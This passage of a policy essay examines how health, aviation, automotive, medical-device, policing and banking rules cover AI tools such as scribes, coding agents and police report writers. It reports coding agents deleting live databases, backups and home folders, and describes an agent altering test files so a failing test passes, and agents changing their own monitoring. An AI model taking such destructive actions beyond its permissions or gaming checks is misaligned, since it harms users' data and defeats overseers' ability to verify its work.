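Expertise is harder to find. A buyer needs someone who knows what a model card leaves out and whether a supplier's error rate is measured per note or per sentence. Large hospitals may have such people, but most GP practices probably don't, although NHS England says practices can ask their regional health bodies for help. Layla McCay of the NHS Confederation, which represents health care organisations, told Digital Health that some organisations lack reliable WiFi. Organisations in that position seem unlikely to have a specialist in language models.

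Small buyers also have little bargaining power. A practice with four doctors can hardly expect Microsoft to keep an old model running for it. Even the US government compromised between March and June 2026, when GSA replaced a flat ban on foreign AI components with more flexible criteria, protected contractors' trade secrets, and capped what a contractor could owe for replacing a system. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections in August.

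Separate checks also waste work. Suppose 100 hospitals each consider three scribes and check 300 notes from each one. At five minutes per note, they would spend 7,500 hours in total. One central team could check 300 notes from each of the registry's 30 suppliers in 750 hours, and every hospital could use the results. Hospitals would still need smaller local tests, since a scribe that works well in London may make more errors with accents in Newcastle. The registry already collects documents and shares them with buyers, so it could share test results in the same way.

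Central testing helps only if a bad result has consequences. Ontario approved scribe vendors even though its own evaluators had seen inaccuracies in most of those vendors' notes. A buyer needs to decide beforehand which errors would rule a product out.

### Opening the files

NHS organisations can already see the evidence that registered suppliers submit. Researchers with the same access could count how many of the 30 files name the language model and its version, count how many give an error rate, and record who measured it. They could also ask 50 hospitals for their scribe contracts and count how many include notice of model changes. They could ask the same hospitals whether they have tested a new version or rejected one. In the United States, researchers could ask agencies for the model documents they have collected on software with built-in AI.

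If most files named the model and included error rates measured by someone other than the supplier, procurement would be covering much of what device law leaves out. NHS England would have good reason to start testing scribes itself if the files mostly contained declarations and three-minute videos.

It would still be unclear whether better information changes what hospitals buy. NHS England could find out through the national support it is setting up for scribes, which begins with outpatient clinics. It could give a random half of the hospitals an independent test report on each scribe, including the model's name, version and known faults. After a year, researchers could compare the products and contract terms each group chose, and count the serious errors in a sample of each group's draft notes.

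## Whether sector rules cover coding aids, police reports and bank tools

No regulator approves a coding aid, a police report writer or a bank's chatbot before its maker sells it. The rules in these fields mostly apply to the work people do with the tool. Aviation authorities check the software in the aircraft, courts question the officer about the report, and bank supervisors examine the bank. These checks can catch a fault in the tool only if it shows up in the work.

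### From suggested lines to commands

The 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot suggested the next line or function of a program, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it or kept typing. Later products answered questions in a chat window, and many now work as agents. A programmer might ask an agent to repair a broken login page. The product sends her request to a language model, along with a list of available actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The model returns a command, and the product runs it and sends back the result. This repeats until the model returns a message that the page works.

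The model only writes text in both kinds of product. A command to erase a folder is harmless as a suggestion on the screen, but an agent may run it before the programmer has read it. The label "coding assistant" covers both tools that complete lines and agents that may have access to files, passwords and live servers.

Anthropic reports that the share of projects with agent activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. People who use its own agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The company studied about 400,000 sessions, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex work. Such users seem less likely than programmers to recognise a dangerous command.

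### How safety-critical industries treat tools

Engineers worried about their tools long before language models existed, because a faulty compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) can introduce an error into a correct program.

In aviation, a standard called DO-178C covers the development of airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for engineers to depend on it. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard specifies. The strictness depends on what the tool could do wrong:

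- If its output becomes part of the airborne software, it could insert an error. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, such a tool must meet Level 1, the strictest of five.
- If it checks software, it could miss an error. It must meet Level 4 or 5 if engineers also use its result to justify cutting back some other step.
- If it replaces only the check that it performs, Level 5 is enough.

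The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires engineers to assess whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce or miss an error in a safety-related part, and how confident they are that they would prevent or detect it. If the tool can't do either, or if they have high confidence in catching the error, the tool gets the lowest "tool confidence level" and needs no qualification. Otherwise the company must qualify the tool, for example by testing it or evaluating how its developer built it.

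Medical device makers commonly follow IEC 62304, which has no comparable scheme for grading tools. It sorts software into classes A, B and C by the harm a failure could cause, with death or serious injury in class C. For classes B and C, the maker must control the tools and settings that could affect the software, including by recording their versions. Most of the standard's other requirements concern the software itself. Under ISO 13485, a separate quality standard, makers are also expected to validate the software they use in their quality systems, in proportion to the risk.

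A company can use a coding aid under all three standards if it checks the code properly. Qualifying the aid itself would be much harder, because the company would have to show that a language model meets a precise specification. This is difficult when the model may give different answers to the same request.

### A function for an infusion pump

Suppose a company makes a pump that delivers a heart drug into a vein. A programmer asks her coding aid for a function that converts the prescribed dose into a pumping rate. For a patient who weighs 70 kilograms and needs 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, from a bag with 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, the correct rate is:

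5 × 70 × 60 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 13.1 millilitres per hour

The 60 converts minutes to hours. If the aid leaves it out, the pump runs at 0.22 millilitres per hour, and the patient gets a sixtieth of the dose.

A mistake like this could kill someone, so the function is probably in class C. Under IEC 62304, the company writes down what the function must do, designs it in detail, and tests it against set acceptance criteria. It then tests the function together with the rest of the software, and tests the complete system against its requirements. Any of these tests should reveal the missing 60 if someone worked out the right answer independently.

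The company would check the code thoroughly, but for the coding aid it would mostly just record which one it used, if the aid could affect the pump's software. Recording a compiler's version number is easy, but a hosted model is harder to record because its developer can update it without notice. When the company applies to sell the pump, the FDA's reviewers would normally look at how the company designed and tested the pump's software, but they wouldn't test the coding aid.

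This works less well if the same aid also writes the tests. It might leave out the 60 again when it calculates the expected answer, and the faulty function would then return 0.22 and pass. The programmer could prevent this by asking a pharmacist for a few worked examples. An engineer applying the aviation rules would also treat the aid as two tools, one that can insert errors and one that can miss them, and would have to qualify it for any check it took over from people.

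### When nobody needs to trust the tool

Someone who thinks these rules are enough can argue that a tool's reliability doesn't matter once somebody has independently verified its output. Mathematicians, for example, can check a proof without knowing whether the person who wrote it is usually right.

Formal verification applies this idea to software. An engineer states a property that a program should have, such as never reading memory outside its own area, and someone writes a proof in a language that a small checking program can read step by step. The checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, whether the author is an expert, a student or a language model with a poor record. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone tried.

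The drawback has been the amount of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the verified compiler CompCert took about three person-years, and the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. As late as May 2026, Yao (2026) wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was still too expensive for most production software. In an earlier trial, described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code completed many complex proof steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the project.

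*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes a much larger project, which Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. This strengthens the argument, because companies may soon be able to demand proofs for code that they now only test.

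However, a proof covers only the property that someone stated. One of the project's results, for a library for RISC-V processors, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. Such a proof also wouldn't check the pump's dose, because a function that leaves out the 60 can run without ever causing a memory error. To check the dose, the company would need to state that the rate equals the dose times the weight times 60, divided by the concentration. If the coding aid wrote that statement and left out the 60 there too, the proof would succeed. So a person who understands the drug still has to read the statement, though this is far less work than reading all the code.

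### What an agent does while it works

Checking the code also misses everything else an agent does. An agent could write a perfect login page and delete customer records in the process, and examining the page wouldn't reveal the deletion.

#### The PocketOS database

PocketOS, founded by Jer Crane, makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the request also deleted the backups.

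According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the problem began in a test environment, but the agent had access tokens with broad permissions that also worked on the live system. Railway's software kept the data and the backups on the same storage volume and let one request delete both without asking for confirmation. Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model. PocketOS started to rebuild its records by hand. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, the incident was resolved with Railway's help.

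Crane is probably right that better permissions would have prevented the loss. But reviewing only the coding tool's output would not have caught the problem, because the harm came from a request to a server rather than from the agent's code. Three companies supplied the model, the product and the hosting, and testing any one of these alone could easily have missed the danger.

#### Codex and the home folder

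In July 2026, several people reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had erased their files while running the model GPT-5.6. When the investor Matt Shumer asked for a clean-up, the agent deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that a Brazilian developer lost the contents of a live database when the agent ran destructive tests on it.

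In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, explained how the agent had deleted users' files. The agent tried to point HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake. This happened most often when people had given the agent full access without turning on either a sandbox, which confines it to certain files, or an automatic review of its actions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such cases extremely rare, said they shouldn't happen even with full access, and promised more safeguards.

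OpenAI had recorded related behaviour in its tests before release, according to eWeek. This supports the case for reviewing the model as well as the product. Someone who had read the test results would have had a reason to try the agent on a machine full of disposable files. OpenAI made both the model and the product, so it already had this information, but the maker of another coding tool built on the same model would have had to find it in OpenAI's documents.

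Neither case shows how often agents do this. OpenAI mentioned a handful of reports but didn't give the total number of sessions. METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents, including ones that weren't coding aids, clearly acted against their users' intentions. It found most of them in its own evaluations and in developers' published documents. The list can't provide a rate because METR included only the cases it found most interesting from its own evaluations, and relied on what companies had made public for most of the others. METR says much worse cases may have gone unreported. It also concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, which is encouraging for companies that monitor their agents, as long as the agents can't change the monitoring.

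#### Where the tool rules stop

The test in the aviation and car standards is whether a tool could put an error into the product or fail to find one. Deleting the company's files does neither, so an agent acceptable under both standards could still delete them. Other rules, such as those on information security, may apply, but they don't specify which agent engineers should trust with a live database.

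An agent's access can also undermine the checks on its output. If the agent can edit the pump's test files, it might make a failing test pass by changing the expected answer. The company could prevent this by running the final tests on a computer the agent can't write to. Similarly, an agent with access only to PocketOS's test environment could not have touched the live data.

### Police reports

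The argument about verified output applies less easily to police software, because no program can prove that a report is true. The best-known product is Draft One, sold by Axon, a large supplier of police body cameras. The American civil liberties group ACLU (2024) describes how it worked at the time. An officer chose a body-camera recording, the software transcribed the audio, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the transcript into a first-person account, which the officer then edited. The resulting report is often the only official account of an incident.

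Draft One processes only the words people speak and ignores the video, according to the digital rights group EFF, which investigated it in 2025. If a driver silently shakes his head when an officer asks to search the car, the draft can't include his answer. The software leaves bracketed gaps where officers should add what they saw, but officers can delete the brackets without adding anything.

EFF found that Draft One didn't save its drafts. The officer copied the text into the report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. If the words "became aggressive" appeared in a report, a defence lawyer couldn't find out whether the officer had chosen them or left them in from the draft. EFF concluded that neither a police chief nor an outside researcher could meaningfully audit how officers used the product. EFF's own audit therefore produced no error rate for the reports.

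*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* includes Axon's reply that every use of Draft One goes into a permanent log, that reports carry a disclaimer by default, and that police have always kept only the final version of a report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) also has sections on audit trails and usage reports. The comparison with ordinary reports is fair up to a point, since officers who write their own reports don't save drafts either. But those officers can explain in court why they chose a word. When an officer uses Draft One, a log entry showing that use doesn't help anyone work out which words were the officer's.

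Some American states have started to regulate police reports written with AI. Under California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, if officers write any part of a report with AI, the report must include a disclosure and the officer's signature confirming that they reviewed it. The police force must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings went into it. A 2025 Utah law requires a disclaimer and the officer's confirmation that they checked the report for accuracy. Neither law requires anyone to test the model or the product before officers use it.

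California's rule about drafts is the most useful of these provisions because it lets someone compare the AI's text with the officer's. A judge who sees a disclaimer knows to be careful, but not which sentences to doubt. Having to sign the report gives the officer a reason to read it closely, but doctors also have to approve their AI-written notes, and some change hardly anything.

### Banks and the models they buy

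In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions by relying on a faulty model. The guidance dealt with models such as credit scores. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it in April 2026.

The section on vendor products in the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* would suit generative AI well. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but says the principles still apply. Under the guidance, a bank should understand how the vendor's model works and what data was used to develop it, have the model validated, and keep comparing its results with what happens in practice. The agencies also advise banks to consider faults that could affect several models at once because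 the models share data or methods.

But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should use its own governance practices to determine how it controls them. A bank that buys a generative model from a vendor therefore won't find rules for checking it in this guidance.

The guidance will exclude only part of many products. Suppose a bank buys software in which a language model extracts each applicant's income and debts from a loan application and passes them to a statistical model that predicts whether the person will repay. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the language model. If the language model mistakes a yearly income for a monthly one, the statistical model will work correctly but with an income figure 12 times too high. A careful examiner could still find the problem, since the guidance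 counts the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk.

Even where the guidance applies, it isn't binding. The OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the guidance sets no enforceable standards and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative tools remain subject to the general risk-management expectations for banks.

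#### What examiners ask

Bank supervisors have begun to look at generative AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers in September that state examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, so examiners could put these questions to many banks that are too small for the federal guidance.

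In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. Following a recent presidential order, the framework uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any AI. The OCC asks examiners to consider the consequences of a failure, how much the software can do by itself and how closely people supervise it. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

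The same reasoning applies to coding aids. A bank might use one product to suggest code to its programmers and another to change its payment system directly. Both might run on the same model, but the OCC's approach would call for much closer attention to the second.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also suggests that a bank write down what a system is for, what it is not designed to do, and which data and systems it may use. Testing and monitoring may have to account for vendors' models that change continuously. These are good suggestions, but they don't bind banks. The law firm says the framework creates no new expectations, though it shows what examiners may ask.

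In September, the banking agencies proposed loosening their guidance on vendors, and comments closed on 16 November. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors make up for a vendor's inability to share information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The bank would still be liable for what the vendor does in regulated activities, so it would have a reason to check, but a vendor that rents its model may not have the answers.

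### What each sector checks

| Work | Tool | Output | User | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | Qualification, if nobody verifies its output as required | Reviews and tests | Little | Development process |
| Car software | Assessment, then qualification if errors could slip through | Reviews and tests | Little | Development process |
| Medical device software | Mostly records and version control | Reviews and tests | Little | Quality system |
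| Other software | No general rule | Whatever the company decides | Whatever the company decides | Depends on the sector |
| Police reports in California | No test required | The officer's review | Signature | Drafts and records of use |
| Generative tools in American banks | Examiners may ask | Examiners may ask | Examiners may ask about supervision | Main target of supervision |

The engineering standards rely on strong checks of the output and cover the tool itself when those checks are weaker. Police forces depend on an officer to check the report, who may have seen more than the software did but may also be tired and eager to finish work. Bank supervisors can ask about almost anything but decide case by case how far to pursue it. Outside the regulated industries, a company that gives an agent access to its live systems may have no specific rule to follow.

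Researchers could test whether checking the output is enough for device software. They could give ten device makers the same specifications and have programmers write half the functions by hand and half with a coding aid. Each company would verify all the functions as usual, and outside experts would then search for remaining errors. If the two halves had similar numbers of serious errors, regulators could continue to leave the aid unassessed. If the AI-assisted half had more, regulators would have reason to assess the aid or require stronger checks, such as proofs.

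This experiment wouldn't cover what agents do to files and servers. To measure that, the makers of coding agents would have to publish, for each access setting, how many times per 100,000 sessions their products delete or change something without permission. If nearly all the damage happened in full-access mode, a safer default might solve most of the problem. If it also happened inside sandboxes, buyers would need to know much more about the model.

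Reviewers could use California's saved drafts to study 500 police reports, comparing each draft and final version with the video and counting the errors that officers corrected, missed or added. They should do the same for reports that officers wrote without AI, since people misremember too. For banks, examiners could ask 50 institutions which generative models are inside the products they buy, when each model last changed, and what the bank tested afterwards. A bank that can't answer is relying on its vendors, even if it claims otherwise in its governance documents.
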